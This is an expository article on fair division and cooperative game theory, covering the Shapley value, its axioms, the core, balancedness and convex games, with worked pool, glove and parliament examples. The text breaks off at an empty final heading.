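# Fair division of a shared benefit among many agents

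## What is to be divided, and among whom

Fair division is the study of how to share something among several agents who each have some claim to it. An agent may be a person, a firm, a state or any other party that can receive a share. Endriss (2010), in *Lecture Notes on Fair Division*, credits the Polish mathematicians Banach, Knaster and Steinhaus with treating cake-cutting as a serious mathematical problem in the 1940s. The subject also draws on game theory, which Serrano (2007), in *Cooperative Games*, dates from 1944, when John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*. A cake exists before it is divided, but agents often have to produce what they will share, and they produce more together than apart. Whoever divides the result must then decide how much of the extra each agent should get.

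In *Fair Distribution*, Moulin describes Teresa, a pianist who earned $50,000 a year, and David, a violinist who earned $100,000, who now clear $210,000 a year as a duo. If their old salaries measure what each brings to the duo, a proportional split looks right, with $70,000 for Teresa and $140,000 for David. If the old salaries are only starting points, the two should split the extra $60,000 equally, which gives Teresa $80,000 and David $130,000. Or perhaps their contributions can't be separated. Then each gets $105,000, and the old salaries matter only as minimums (if the duo had earned $190,000, David would keep his $100,000 and Teresa would get $90,000). The choice of split depends on how the old salaries are interpreted, which can't be determined from the figures alone.

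### Coalitions and their worth

Two agents either work together or don't, but with three or more, some can work together without the rest. Game theorists call any non-empty group of agents a coalition, and the group of all of them the grand coalition, N. The worth of a coalition S, written v(S), is the benefit its members can produce without the others. The characteristic function gives the worth of every coalition. There are 2ⁿ − 1 coalitions of n agents, so three agents need seven numbers and thirty agents need more than a billion.

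The list also leaves out who talks to whom, in what order, and what each of them knows. Serrano defends this omission by arguing that predictions from more detailed models can be highly sensitive to those details.

A single number v(S) can describe what a coalition S can achieve only under transferable utility, which means that agents can pass the benefit between them one for one, like money. The coalition can then reach any list of payoffs that adds up to v(S) or less. If three agents jointly build a house and a boat, value them differently, and cannot transfer utility this way, the model must include every list of payoffs each coalition could reach.

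A division is efficient if no other feasible division makes some agent better off without making another worse off. With transferable utility, this means handing out all of v(N). Efficiency rules out waste but very little else. Endriss points out that giving everything to one agent is efficient whenever that agent always wants more.

The disagreement point is what each agent gets if the agents reach no agreement. A natural choice is the list of stand-alone worths, v({i}) for each agent i. These n numbers describe a total breakdown, so they leave out the case in which one agent walks away and the others keep cooperating. How much such group threats should count is unsettled. In *Nash Bargaining in Coalitional Games* (Vohra and Ray, 2025), the agents bargain over what they get beyond their individual disagreement payoffs, and the worths of larger coalitions enter only as constraints on the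 agreement.

A division rule assigns a share to every agent in each problem of a given kind. Rules differ in the information they need. A rule that divides by contribution, or that gives every subgroup at least what it could get alone, needs the worth of each coalition. A rule that splits the gain from agreement needs a disagreement point, one that divides by claims needs the size of each claim, and one that rules out envy needs the agents' preferences.

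### A pool of six units

Suppose agents 1, 2 and 3 put 1, 2 and 3 units of some resource, respectively, into a pool. The pool's value depends only on the total and grows faster than the total.

The version in which value is the square of the total comes from Wei Dai's thought experiment in *Fair division of blackhole negentropy* (2009). The members of an advanced civilisation each own some matter. Every useful activity produces entropy, which they must dump somewhere. A black hole's capacity for entropy grows with the square of its mass, so one shared hole can hold more than many private ones made from the same matter. In the discussion under the post, a cube replaces the square, which makes the case more instructive.

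| Coalition | Units | Worth if value is the square | Worth if value is the cube |
|---|---|---|---|
| {1} | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| {2} | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| {3} | 3 | 9 | 27 |
| {1, 2} | 3 | 9 | 27 |
| {1, 3} | 4 | 16 | 64 |
| {2, 3} | 5 | 25 | 125 |
| {1, 2, 3} | 6 | 36 | 216 |

With the square, all the gain from cooperation comes from pairs. The agents make 1 + 4 + 9 = 14 alone, and the remaining 22 is the sum of what each pair gains by cooperating (4, 6 and 12). With the cube, they make 36 alone and the three pairs add 18, 36 and 90, for a subtotal of 180. The other 36 of the full 216 is produced only when all three agents cooperate.

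Three simple rules already disagree about how to divide the 216.

| Rule | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 72 | 72 | 72 |
| In proportion to units | 36 | 72 | 108 |
| Stand-alone worth plus an equal part of the surplus | 61 | 68 | 87 |

In the bottom row, the surplus is the 216 total minus the 36 that the agents could make separately. This leaves 180, so each agent gets 60 on top of the 1, 8 or 27 it could make alone. The choice of division makes little difference to agent 2. Agent 1 gets twice as much under equal shares as under proportional ones, and agent 3 gets a third less.

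"Proportional" is ambiguous. One participant in the discussion of Wei Dai's post asked whether to measure a contribution by its mass or by the negentropy (the useful capacity) that it would yield. In the cube pool, dividing in proportion to stand-alone worth gives shares of 6, 48 and 162, so agent 1 gets a sixth of what it got under the proportional rule in the table. Another participant raised a deeper objection that a characteristic function lists only worths, not contributions, so somebody has to add the units to the model before a proportional rule means anything. This is easy for the pool, but if one partner in a company brings capital and another brings a patent, most of their argument may be about how to measure the contributions.

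Moulin ties this to Aristotle's maxim that we should treat equals equally and unequals unequally, in proportion to the relevant similarities and differences. The difficulty is deciding which ones are relevant. Agent 3 put in three times as much as agent 1, could make 27 times as much alone, and was exactly as necessary as agent 1 to the last 36 of the total.

### Three senses of "continuous"

The benefit, the contributions and the set of agents can each be continuous, and the consequences have little to do with one another.

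A continuous benefit, like money or cake, is one that the agents can divide at will. Any shares that add up to the total are possible, so equal agents can always get equal shares. A book is indivisible, and Endriss treats the allocation of such goods as a combinatorial optimisation problem. Lotteries partly make up for indivisibility. For a server that can run only one job at a time, Moulin randomises the order of the jobs so that the expected number each user has completed by any date matches a chosen division rule.

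Continuous claims or contributions can take any real value, such as 2.7 units. A division rule is then a function of real variables, and one can ask whether a tiny change in a contribution changes the shares only slightly, or what happens if an agent presents one contribution as many small ones.

A continuum model has infinitely many agents, like the points on a line. No single agent affects the total, only groups of agents have any weight, and integrals replace sums. Aumann (1964), in *Markets with a Continuum of Traders*, proposed this as the natural model of perfect competition, in which no trader can move a price. Neyman (2002), in *Values of games with infinitely many players*, describes mixed cases, with an "ocean" of individually insignificant players alongside a few big ones who each keep some influence. The continuum is useful because it approximates large finite groups and is easier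 to analyse.

The pool has a divisible benefit and would accept contributions of any size, but it has three agents, and each of them matters.

### Arguing from axioms

Examples like Teresa and David's prompt conflicting intuitions, and adding more examples rarely resolves the conflict. Theorists therefore usually argue about rules through axioms. *What's in an axiom?* (Endriss and Schmidtlein, 2025) defines an axiom in this field as a property that someone has defended on normative grounds and stated in exact mathematical terms. Such an axiom is meant to be obviously desirable, rather than obviously true as in logic, so it is easier to dispute. The theorist lists the properties that a fair rule should have, then works out which rules have all of them. Many rules may qualify. If exactly one does, the result is called a characterisation, and if none does, it is called an impossibility theorem.

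The cube pool can produce all of these outcomes if the contributions vary. Suppose the division must be efficient and no agent may get less than its stand-alone worth. These two axioms eliminate one rule from the table, equal shares, but leave many others. With contributions of 1, 1 and 10, the pool is worth 1,728 and an equal share is 576, but the agent with ten units could make 1,000 alone. The proportional rule satisfies both axioms because an agent who puts c units into a pool of T gets c × T², which is at least c³. Giving each agent its stand-alone worth plus an equal part of the surplus also satisfies them, since the surplus is never negative.

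A further axiom requires the gap between two agents' shares to equal the gap between their stand-alone worths, on the ground that cooperation should not change the existing difference between them. Each agent i must then get v({i}) + k, with the same k for all, and efficiency fixes k at the surplus divided by n. This leaves only the rule in the bottom row of the table. The stand-alone floor is now redundant because it follows from the other two axioms. Checking for such redundancy is standard, and *On the axiomatic method and its recent applications to game theory* (Thomson, 2001), a user's guide to the method, covers the logical independence of axioms.

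No rule can produce the required gaps between shares and also keep the shares in the ratio of the units. With contributions of 1, 2 and 3, the gap between the shares of agents 1 and 2 must be 8 − 1 = 7 and their ratio must be 1 to 2, so they get 7 and 14. Agent 3 should then get 21 according to the ratio, but 14 + 19 = 33 according to the gap.

These are toy proofs, since the axioms come close to restating the rules. A characterisation is worth more when its axioms look nothing like the rule they single out, and Moulin's *Equal or proportional division of a surplus, and other methods* (1987) is a better example. It considers a joint venture whose members differ only in what they gave up to join, and characterises equal and proportional sharing of the surplus with four axioms. Two axioms deal with changes in what groups of members gave up and two with changes in the size of the surplus, and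 none gives a formula for anyone's share.

Such a proof moves the argument from the rule to the axioms, where it may be easier to have, but somebody who rejects an axiom has no reason to accept the rule. Endriss and Schmidtlein are clear that mathematics cannot show which properties are reasonable to demand. They also report that Charles Plott thought impossibility results oblige us to change our philosophical positions, while Philippe Mongin warned against reading too much into technical results. Plott seems right that a proven conflict forces someone to give up a demand, but the proof does not show which one.

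### What the worths take for granted

The model assumes that agents can enforce their agreements. If three agents agree to pool their units and split 216 in a certain way, they do so, whether because of a contract, a court or something else. This assumption separates cooperative game theory from non-cooperative game theory, in which an agreement holds only if keeping it is in each party's interest. Ray and Vohra (2013), in *Coalition Formation*, also set enforcement aside, but they stress that solving it does not make the negotiations cooperative, since agents who can bind themselves to any deal may still manoeuvre over which deal to sign.

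The other assumption is that a coalition's worth does not depend on what outsiders do. Serrano notes that using a characteristic function implicitly assumes that agents outside a coalition S cannot prevent S from getting the worth the function assigns to it. In the pool this holds by construction, since agents 1 and 2 make 27 together whatever agent 3 does with its units.

Cartels are a standard case where a table of worths fails. The table gives each group a single number, but what a firm earns outside the cartel depends on what the other firms do. Suppose three identical firms produce at no cost, choose their quantities independently, and sell at a price of 12 minus total output. A cartel of all three earns 36, or 12 each if they split it equally. If one firm leaves and the other two stay together, the lone firm and the pair earn 16 each. If the other two also part, each firm earns 9. A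 firm thinking of leaving therefore has to predict what the others will do. The remaining two would have 8 each if they stayed together and 9 each if they parted, so the firm should expect 9 and stay in the cartel, where an equal split gives it 12.

Economists call such effects externalities, and Parkash Chander regards them as an important feature of many situations that otherwise suit the cooperative approach. The usual way to represent them is a partition function, which gives each coalition a worth for every way the outsiders might group themselves. Without externalities, theorists commonly presume that agents who can sign any contract will end up with an efficient one. Ray and Vohra conclude that with externalities and permanently binding agreements, inefficient outcomes are a robust possibility among three or more agents, and that the freedom to renegotiate does not always remove them.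 In *Bargaining, Coalitions and Externalities*, De Clippel and Serrano (2008) use Eric Maskin's bargaining theory to construct a four-player example whose only solution is inefficient, even though no coalition ever benefits from a merger among the others. They add that many existing methods for sharing profits assume efficiency or derive it. Such a method divides v(N) whether or not the agents would actually produce it.

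## Pay each agent its average marginal contribution

An agent's marginal contribution to a coalition is the change in what the coalition can produce when the agent joins. Hart (1990), in *Advances in Value Theory*, calls payment by marginal contribution a principle of long standing in economics. The principle is appealing because an agent who gets less than it adds subsidises the others, and one who gets more is subsidised by them. But an agent's marginal contribution depends on which agents have already joined. In the cube pool, agent 1 adds 1 if it arrives first and 91 if it arrives last.

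Paying every agent as if it had arrived last doesn't work. In the cube pool, the last-in contributions are 91, 152 and 189, which add up to 432, twice the pool's value of 216. *The Shapley Value*, by Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, gives a simpler case in which a group makes 1 together and nothing if anyone is missing, so every member's last-in contribution is 1. Paying every agent as if it had arrived first hands out too little, only 36 of the 216 in the cube pool.

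Lloyd Shapley's 1953 solution was to average each agent's marginal contribution over all the orders in which the agents could arrive. The agents actually agree together, so none has a better claim to come first or last. The contributions in any one order add up to exactly v(N), so the averages do too. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, described the result as an unbiased measure of what a player can expect to add to a randomly formed coalition.

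| Order of arrival | Agent 1 adds | Agent 2 adds | Agent 3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 1 | 26 | 189 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 1 | 152 | 63 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 19 | 8 | 189 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 91 | 8 | 117 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 37 | 152 | 27 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 91 | 98 | 27 |
| Average | 40 | 74 | 102 |

In general, with n agents, the Shapley value of agent i is

φᵢ = Σ [(|S| − 1)! (n − |S|)! / n!] × [v(S) − v(S∖{i})],

where the sum runs over all coalitions S that contain i. The first bracket is the fraction of orders in which i arrives just after the other members of S. With three agents it is 1/3 for i alone, 1/6 for each pair and 1/3 for the grand coalition.

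In the square pool, the same calculation gives 6, 12 and 18, which happens to be proportional to units. In the cube pool, agent 3 gets 6 less than its proportional share, and the other two get more than theirs.

An agent's average marginal contribution can differ a lot from its size. Serrano considers a parliament of 100 seats where 51 votes pass a law, so a party adds something only if its arrival turns a losing coalition into a winning one. With two parties of 48 seats and four of one seat, each one-seat party gets 0.1 of the power, ten times its share of the seats, because the big parties compete for its vote. With two parties of 46 seats, one of 5 and three of 1, the party with 5 seats gets a third of the power, as much as each big party, and the smallest three get nothing. The Shapley value measures only what changes when an agent arrives, so these results will seem odd to anyone who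 thinks of contribution as effort or investment.

### Four axioms and a short proof

Shapley derived the value from four axioms:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to v(N).
- Symmetry: two agents who add the same amount to every coalition get the same share.
- Null player: an agent who adds nothing to any coalition gets nothing.
- Additivity: if the worths in one game are the sums of the worths in two others, each agent's share is the sum of its shares in those two.

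The null player axiom already excludes some familiar rules. If a fourth agent with no units joined the cube pool, the axiom would require its share to be zero, but equal division would give it 54, and stand-alone worth plus an equal share of the surplus would give it 45.

Czarnecki, Korniak and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Indivisible Payoffs through Shapley Value*, set out a short uniqueness proof that uses an idea of the economist John Harsanyi. The Harsanyi dividend of a coalition is the surplus that it creates beyond what its smaller subgroups already create. For a single agent this is its stand-alone worth, and for a larger coalition S it is

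Δ(S) = v(S) − Σ Δ(T), summed over all smaller coalitions T inside S.

Each dividend Δ(S) defines a small game in which a coalition is worth Δ(S) if it includes all of S and zero otherwise. These small games add up to the original one. In each game, agents outside S add nothing, so they get nothing. The members of S are interchangeable, so they get equal shares, which must be Δ(S)/|S| by efficiency. By additivity, an agent's share of the whole is the sum of its shares of the dividends. No other division can satisfy the four axioms. The average over orders satisfies them, so it must be this division.

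| Dividend in the cube pool | Amount | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each agent alone | 36 | 1 | 8 | 27 |
| {1, 2} | 18 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| {1, 3} | 36 | 18 | 0 | 18 |
| {2, 3} | 90 | 0 | 45 | 45 |
| {1, 2, 3} | 36 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Total | 216 | 40 | 74 | 102 |

The method splits each dividend equally among the agents who share it, rather than in proportion to their units, so the shares depend on who counts as one agent, and an agent may change its share by posing as several.

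Dividends can also be negative. If any two of three agents can take a prize of 1, each pair has a dividend of 1 and the three together have a dividend of 1 − 3 = −2. Each agent gets 1/2 + 1/2 − 2/3 = 1/3, although any two could do better by excluding the third.

### The objection to additivity

Additivity is the axiom people question most often. Serrano thinks it has less normative content than the other three and regards it as a mathematical property that keeps the calculation simple.

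Additivity does, however, prevent disputes over whether to divide pools separately or together. Division in proportion to stand-alone worth satisfies the other three axioms in both the square pool and the cube pool. If the agents run both pools with separate accounts, agent 1 gets about 2.6 from the first and 6 from the second. With one account, the total is 252, agent 1's stand-alone worth is 2 out of 50, and it gets about 10.1. Agent 1 will want one account and agent 3 will want two, even though the choice doesn't change what each agent produced. Hart also interprets additivity as a condition on uncertain games: if the agents will play one of two equally likely games, the value of their position beforehand should be the average of the two values.

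An egalitarian may reply that the accounts *should* be merged, so that an agent who does badly in one venture can do better in the other. Neyman (1989), in *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value*, weakens this objection by showing that the axioms need to hold only for a game's own subgames, which are what remains when some agents stay out, and for the games that can be built by adding and subtracting those subgames. We therefore have to accept additivity only across parts of the same venture, not across unrelated ventures.

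Young (1982), in *Axiomatizing the Shapley Value without Linearity*, replaces additivity and the null player axiom with strong monotonicity, which requires that an agent that adds at least as much to every coalition in one game as in another also gets at least as much in the first. The Shapley value is the only efficient and symmetric rule with this property. Young's proof needs only the weaker condition that an agent's share depends solely on its own marginal contributions.

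The cube pool shows how this condition can determine an agent's share. Agent 1 contributes nothing to what agents 2 and 3 produce alone or as a pair, so removing those amounts doesn't change its contributions or, therefore, its share. The remaining 91 consists of 1 from agent 1 alone, 18 from {1, 2}, 36 from {1, 3} and 36 that requires all three agents.

Agent 2's share of this 91 depends only on the two amounts in which it has a part, the 18 and the 36 that needs everyone, which total 54. Agent 3 has a part only in the 36, which the three agents split equally by symmetry, so it gets 12 of the 54. Agents 1 and 2 are interchangeable in these two amounts, so they get 21 each. Agent 2's share of the 91 is therefore 21. The same reasoning gives agent 3 a share of 30, which leaves 40 for agent 1.

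Young's condition seems to be more than the slight strengthening of the null player axiom that he thought it was. Suppose agents 2 and 3 discover how to make 30 more whenever they work together. Agent 1 adds what it added before, so the Shapley value still gives it 40, and the other two get 15 more each. A rule that divides the whole surplus equally would give each of the three 10 more. Someone who believes that partners should share each other's good luck has a reason to reject Young's condition, whether or not they like additivity.

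Another route compares what agents owe to each other. Myerson, in *Conference Structures and Fair Allocation Rules*, studied how a division might depend on which groups hold planning conferences, and called a rule fair if every conference benefits all its members equally. His rule has the property of balanced contributions, which means that agent i loses as much from j's departure as j loses from i's:

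φᵢ(N) − φᵢ(N∖{j}) = φⱼ(N) − φⱼ(N∖{i}).

This equation and efficiency together determine the Shapley value step by step, from small groups to large ones. A pair must split its surplus equally. In the cube pool, agent 1 gets 10 when paired with agent 2 and 19 when paired with agent 3. When agents 2 and 3 are paired, they get 53 and 72. Balanced contributions then require agent 2 to get 53 − 19 = 34 more than agent 1, and agent 3 to get 72 − 10 = 62 more than agent 1. Since the three shares must add up to 216, they are 40, 74 and 102.

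The argument needs neither additivity nor a separate symmetry axiom, but it assumes that losses should be compared in amounts of money rather than as fractions of each agent's share. Agents 1 and 3 would each lose 30 if the other left, which is three quarters of agent 1's share but less than a third of agent 3's. *Balanced contributions, consistency, and value for games with externalities* (Casajus, Funaki and Huettner, 2025) extends the property to games with externalities, such as the cartel.

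In *Potential, Value, and Consistency*, Hart and Mas-Colell address the problem that last-in contributions don't add up. They assign each group of agents a number, its potential, so that the members' last-in contributions to the potential add up to the group's worth. Only one assignment of potentials does this. In the cube pool, the potential is 120 for all three agents together, and 80, 46 and 18 for the groups without agents 1, 2 and 3. Subtracting each of these from 120 gives last-in contributions of 40, 74 and 102, which are again the agents' Shapley values.

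Self-interested agents can arrive at the same division. Serrano describes a procedure, also due to Hart and Mas-Colell, in which a random agent proposes a division and may have to leave with nothing if anyone rejects it. In the version where a rejected proposer always leaves, agent 1 can keep 91 when it proposes, because the others would have only 125 without it. It gets 19 when agent 2 proposes and 10 when agent 3 does, which is what it would get if the proposer left. Its average share is therefore 40.

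### When agents cannot pay one another

If agents can pay one another, they can achieve the Shapley value even when they are dividing goods. They choose the allocation with the greatest total value and then compensate one another until each has its share. Moulin proposed this in 1992. Curello and Jindani (2025) study a range of collective choices with transfers, including public goods and settling debts, and show that the Shapley value of the stand-alone game is the only solution with certain desirable properties.

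There is no single agreed way to extend the Shapley value to settings without money, and Serrano lists three main extensions. Hart requires at least that an extension match the Shapley value when utility is transferable and match the Nash bargaining solution (which maximises the product of the gains) when there are two agents. Rescaling one agent's payoffs should also rescale that agent's value and change nothing else. Aumann's *An Axiomatization of the Non-Transferable Utility Value* gives axioms for Shapley's own extension. Hart later characterised Harsanyi's rival extension with formally identical axioms, applied to a list of payoffs for every coalition instead of only the grand coalition, so the axioms alone don't decide between the two.

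In *Fair Division by Contribution*, Bei, Lu and colleagues (2026) keep the original value as a benchmark and ask how close an allocation can get to it. In their example, a funding agency has $200,000 for five proposals, each of which can use at most $100,000. The worth of a group of proposals is the greatest impact they could produce with the whole budget.

| Proposal | Impact per $1,000 | Shapley value | Funding needed to reach it ($1,000) | Closest feasible funding ($1,000) |
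|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 856.7 | 85.7 | 61.9 |
| B | 3.1 | 166.7 | 53.8 | 38.9 |
| C | 3 | 156.7 | 52.2 | 37.8 |
| D | 2 | 90 | 45.0 | 32.5 |
| E | 1 | 40 | 40.0 | 28.9 |

Giving every proposal its Shapley value would cost about $277,000. If the agency gives all five the same fraction of their Shapley values, it can afford about 72%. This produces an impact of 947, compared with 764 for an equal split. Funding A and B in full would produce 1,310, but C would get nothing despite being almost as productive as B.

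An allocation is α-approximately Shapley value fair if every agent gets at least 1/α of its Shapley value. Such an allocation also achieves at least 1/α of the greatest possible total, because the Shapley values add up to that total. In the funding example, the smallest possible α is about 1.38.

Bei and colleagues prove that α = ln n + 1 is always achievable when valuations are concave, meaning that extra units of a good never become more valuable as an agent gets more. In their proof, the agents arrive in random order, and after each arrival all the goods are reassigned among those present to maximise total value. A newcomer's marginal contribution is at most the value of the bundle it gets on arrival, because the others now share fewer goods and their total value can't be higher than before. The j-th agent to arrive is equally likely to be any of the j present, so on average it gets 1/j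 of each good.

Giving every agent its average arrival bundle would therefore take 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n times the supply of each good, which is at most ln n + 1. Dividing all the bundles by ln n + 1 makes them fit within the supply, and by concavity each bundle keeps at least 1/(ln n + 1) of its value.

No general guarantee can do much better. Suppose there is one good and each agent values it far more than the next-ranked agent does. The agent ranked i then adds much value only if it arrives before everyone ranked above it, which has probability 1/i, so it needs about 1/i of the good to get its Shapley value. With 1,000 such agents, no allocation can give every agent more than about 13% of its Shapley value. Lotteries over allocations don't help, because the average allocation does at least as well.

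Less extreme cases have better bounds. If agents can use only limited amounts, α = ln D + 2 is achievable, where D is the ratio of total demand to supply for the most wanted good. For linear valuations without such limits, α never needs to exceed either the number of distinct types of agent or ln γ + 1, where γ is the largest ratio between two agents' valuations of the same good. For example, if no agent values any good more than ten times as much as another agent does, every agent can get at least 30% of its Shapley value.

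All these results require the agents' valuations to be on a common scale. Doubling one agent's valuations raises its entitlement, which makes sense if they measure the impact of a research grant, but much less sense if they measure how much someone likes cake.

Symmetry is impossible when two agents together create one indivisible object, because only one of them can have it. Czarnecki and colleagues therefore round each Shapley value up or down to a whole number, taking account of groups. In one of their examples, three right-wing parties are jointly entitled to two committee seats and two left-wing parties to one, so the Shapley values are 2/3 for each party on the right and 1/2 for each on the left. Rounding up the largest values would give the right all three seats, but their method gives it two.

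### Computing the value

The formula uses the worth of every coalition, and 100 agents can form about 10³⁰ of them. Exact computation is #P-complete even for some simple valuations, so a fast general method is very unlikely to exist. Special structure sometimes makes the calculation easy. In the square pool, an agent's value is its units times the total, however many agents there are. Another example is a single good that goes to whoever values it most. If three agents value it at 12, 6 and 3, the top agent alone gets the first 6 of the 12, the top two split the next 3 equally, and all three split the last 3 equally, so their shares are 8.5, 2.5 and 1.

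Otherwise, one can estimate the agent's payment by averaging its marginal contributions over T random orders of arrival. If these contributions lie in a range of width R, the probability that the estimate is off by t or more is at most 2 exp(−2Tt²/R²), by Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on averages of independent draws. Halving t while keeping this bound the same therefore takes four times as many orders.

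Bei and colleagues turn this into a bound on relative error for concave valuations. With such valuations, an agent's marginal contribution lies between zero and what it could make with all the goods to itself. The agent arrives first in 1/n of the orders, so its Shapley value is at least 1/n of that amount. Therefore, n² ln(2n/δ)/(2η²) orders are enough to estimate every agent's value to within a fraction η, with probability at least 1 − δ. For 100 agents, a 5% error and 99% confidence, this is about 20 million orders, which means computing about two billion worths instead of 10³⁰.

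The relative bound doesn't apply to the cube pool, where agent 1 makes 1 alone but can add as much as 91, so R is 90. By the general inequality, an estimate of agent 1's value from 1,000 random orders would be within 5 of the true value, 40, more than 99% of the time.

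## Leave no subgroup better off on its own

Agents who each get their average marginal contribution may still do better by leaving together. If any two of three agents can take a prize of 1, this division gives each agent a third, but two of them could leave and take half each. Agents who are free to regroup are unlikely to keep to such a division for long.

A subgroup that gets less than it could make on its own can also object that the division is unfair, even when nobody can leave. Suppose the agents in the square pool split the 36 equally, 12 each. Agents 2 and 3 then get 24 together but could make 25 without agent 1. Agent 1 adds only 11 to what they make and gets 12. The extra 1 comes from agents 2 and 3, who might be willing to give it up but never agreed to.

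The core is the set of divisions that leave no coalition in this position. A division x is in the core if the shares add up to v(N) and

Σ xᵢ ≥ v(S), summed over the members of S, for every coalition S.

Serrano traces the idea to Francis Edgeworth, who in 1881 called such outcomes "final settlements", and to Donald Gillies, who reinvented it for game theory in the 1950s.

With three agents, a division in the core gives each agent at least what it can make alone and at most its last-in contribution. If an agent got more than that, the other two would have less than they could make as a pair.

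| Range of each share in the core | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square pool (total 36) | 1 to 11 | 4 to 20 | 9 to 27 |
| Cube pool (total 216) | 1 to 91 | 8 to 152 | 27 to 189 |

Any division of the total within these ranges is in the core. Equal shares are outside the core in the square pool but well inside it in the cube pool, where agents 2 and 3 together get 144 and could make only 125 without agent 1. Shares in proportion to units are in the core in both pools, and would be for any contributions, because a smaller pool makes less per unit. The core is therefore more useful for ruling out divisions than for choosing one, though it rules out little in the cube pool.

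### The scarce glove

In other games the core contains only one division. Suppose agents 1 and 2 each own a left glove and agent 3 owns a right glove. A matching pair is worth 1 and an unmatched glove is worth nothing. Agents 1 and 3 can make 1 together, which is as much as all three agents can make, so in any core division they get all of it and agent 2 gets nothing. Agents 2 and 3 can also make 1 together, so agent 1 gets nothing either. So the only division in the core is (0, 0, 1).

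The Shapley value is (1/6, 1/6, 2/3). Agent 1 adds 1 only if it arrives after agent 3 and before agent 2, which happens in one of the six orders. The same holds for agent 2, with the roles of agents 1 and 2 swapped. Agent 3 adds 1 unless it arrives first.

The Shapley value isn't stable here because agents 1 and 2 can undercut each other. If agent 3 is about to pair up with agent 1 and pay it anything above zero, agent 2 will offer its own glove for slightly less, since it would otherwise get nothing. Agent 1 can then undercut agent 2, and so on until the price of a left glove reaches zero.

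Serrano describes a more formal version of this competition. A randomly chosen broker announces a price for every agent's asset, and the prices must add up to v(N). Each of the others can sell to the broker at its announced price, or refuse and buy whichever assets it wants at the announced prices. If agent 1 is the broker and prices the gloves at 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, agent 3 will refuse to sell, buy a left glove for 0.1 and end up with 0.9. Only core prices leave no such bargains, and in equilibrium the broker announces the core prices that it likes best. (In large markets, the core shrinks towards the outcome of competitive trading.)

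The obvious objection is that the core rewards scarcity and gives substitutes nothing, however useful they are. Every pair needs a left glove, so the two left-glove owners are jointly as necessary as agent 3. Their shares also depend heavily on small changes among the other agents. If a fourth agent joins with a second right glove, the core allows agents 1 and 2 to receive any amount from 0 to 1 each, as long as both receive the same amount.

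Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, replies that the Shapley value measures what each agent contributes on average, whereas the core describes what each agent could insist on. Agent 1 can't insist on anything, since agent 3 can replace it without any loss.

If agents can switch partners freely, this seems to describe bargaining power correctly, but it doesn't show that bargaining power should determine the shares. Someone who thinks it shouldn't can accept the description and still prefer the Shapley value, provided that something prevents agent 3 from leaving. Garrido-Merchán makes a similar distinction for teams of learning programs. If the programs have separate owners, the core shows whether the team will stay together. If one owner has them all, none can leave, and the core is only a diagnostic.

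### When no division is stable

In the three-agent majority game, where any two agents can take the prize of 1, the core is empty. For a division to be in the core, each of the three pairs must get at least 1. Adding up these requirements counts every agent twice, so the three shares must total at least 1.5, but there is only 1 to divide.

The same happens in another of Serrano's 100-seat parliaments, where one party has 35 seats, five others have 13 each, and a majority wins a prize of 1. If the large party takes everything, the five small ones can vote together and get 1/5 each. The large party can then offer 1/3 to each of two small parties and keep 1/3 for itself, which all three prefer. Whatever the parties agree, some coalition can overturn it in this way. The Shapley value still exists, and gives the large party 1/3 and each small party 2/15, but a coalition can overturn that division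 too.

Olga Bondareva and Lloyd Shapley independently found the exact condition for the core to be non-empty. Give each coalition S a weight λ(S) of zero or more, so that for every agent the weights of the coalitions it belongs to add up to 1. The core is non-empty if and only if

Σ λ(S) v(S) ≤ v(N)

for every such choice of weights. A game that meets this condition is called balanced.

Serrano explains the weights as fractions of time. Each agent divides its working day among several coalitions, and all the members of a coalition work in it for the same part of the day. The condition requires that no such timetable produces more than everyone working together all day. In the majority game, each pair can work together for half the day, which keeps every agent fully occupied and produces 1.5.

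One direction of the theorem is easy to prove. If x is in the core, each coalition's worth is at most what its members get. If we weight these inequalities by λ(S) and add them, each agent's share appears with a total weight of 1, so the weighted sum of the coalitions' worths is at most v(N). The other direction follows from the duality theorem of linear programming, which implies that the smallest total that could satisfy every coalition equals the output of the best timetable. In the majority game, both are 1.5.

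Dehez and Pacini (2024), in *A note on the relation between the Shapley value and the core*, write out the condition for three agents as five inequalities. If separate coalitions never lose by merging, only one of the five matters:

v({1, 2}) + v({1, 3}) + v({2, 3}) ≤ 2 v(N).

The square pool satisfies it with 50 against 72, and the cube pool with 216 against 432.

### Convex games

Both pools also satisfy a stronger condition called convexity, which means that an agent never adds less to a larger coalition than to a smaller one inside it. This holds because adding units to a pool raises its square or cube by more when the pool is larger. The glove market isn't convex, because agent 1 adds 1 when joining agent 3 alone but nothing when agent 2 is already there too.

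The core of a convex game always contains the Shapley value. *Cores of Convex Games* (Oyama, 2023) gives a short proof that goes back to Shapley. Suppose the agents arrive in some order and each receives its marginal contribution. When a member of any coalition S arrives, the earlier members of S are already there, perhaps with some outsiders. By convexity, the new arrival adds at least as much as it would have added to those earlier members alone. The amounts the members of S would have added without outsiders sum to v(S), so together they receive at least v(S).

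Every order of arrival therefore produces a division in the core. The average of several core divisions is also in the core, because a coalition that gets at least its worth in each of them gets at least its worth on average. The Shapley value is such an average, so it is in the core. Oyama also shows that the order-of-arrival payments are the corners of the core, so every other core division is a weighted average of them.

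Convexity is sufficient but not necessary for the core to contain the Shapley value. In an example from Dehez and Pacini, three agents make 25, 15 and 20 alone. Agents 1 and 2 make 40 together, 1 and 3 make 69, and 2 and 3 make 66. The core is non-empty if all three together make at least 91, but it contains the Shapley value only if they make at least 97, and the game is convex only if they make at least 115. If they make 91, the Shapley value gives agents 2 and 3 a combined 62, which is 4 less than they could make as a pair.

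Dehez and Pacini also calculate how restrictive these conditions are. They consider three-agent games that have a non-empty core and in which merging never hurts, and treat every possible set of pair worths (as fractions of the total surplus) as equally likely. The Shapley value is in the core in 64% of these games, and 30% are convex. Real joint ventures aren't random draws from this set, so these percentages don't measure how often the two solutions conflict in practice.

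### Making the largest complaint as small as possible

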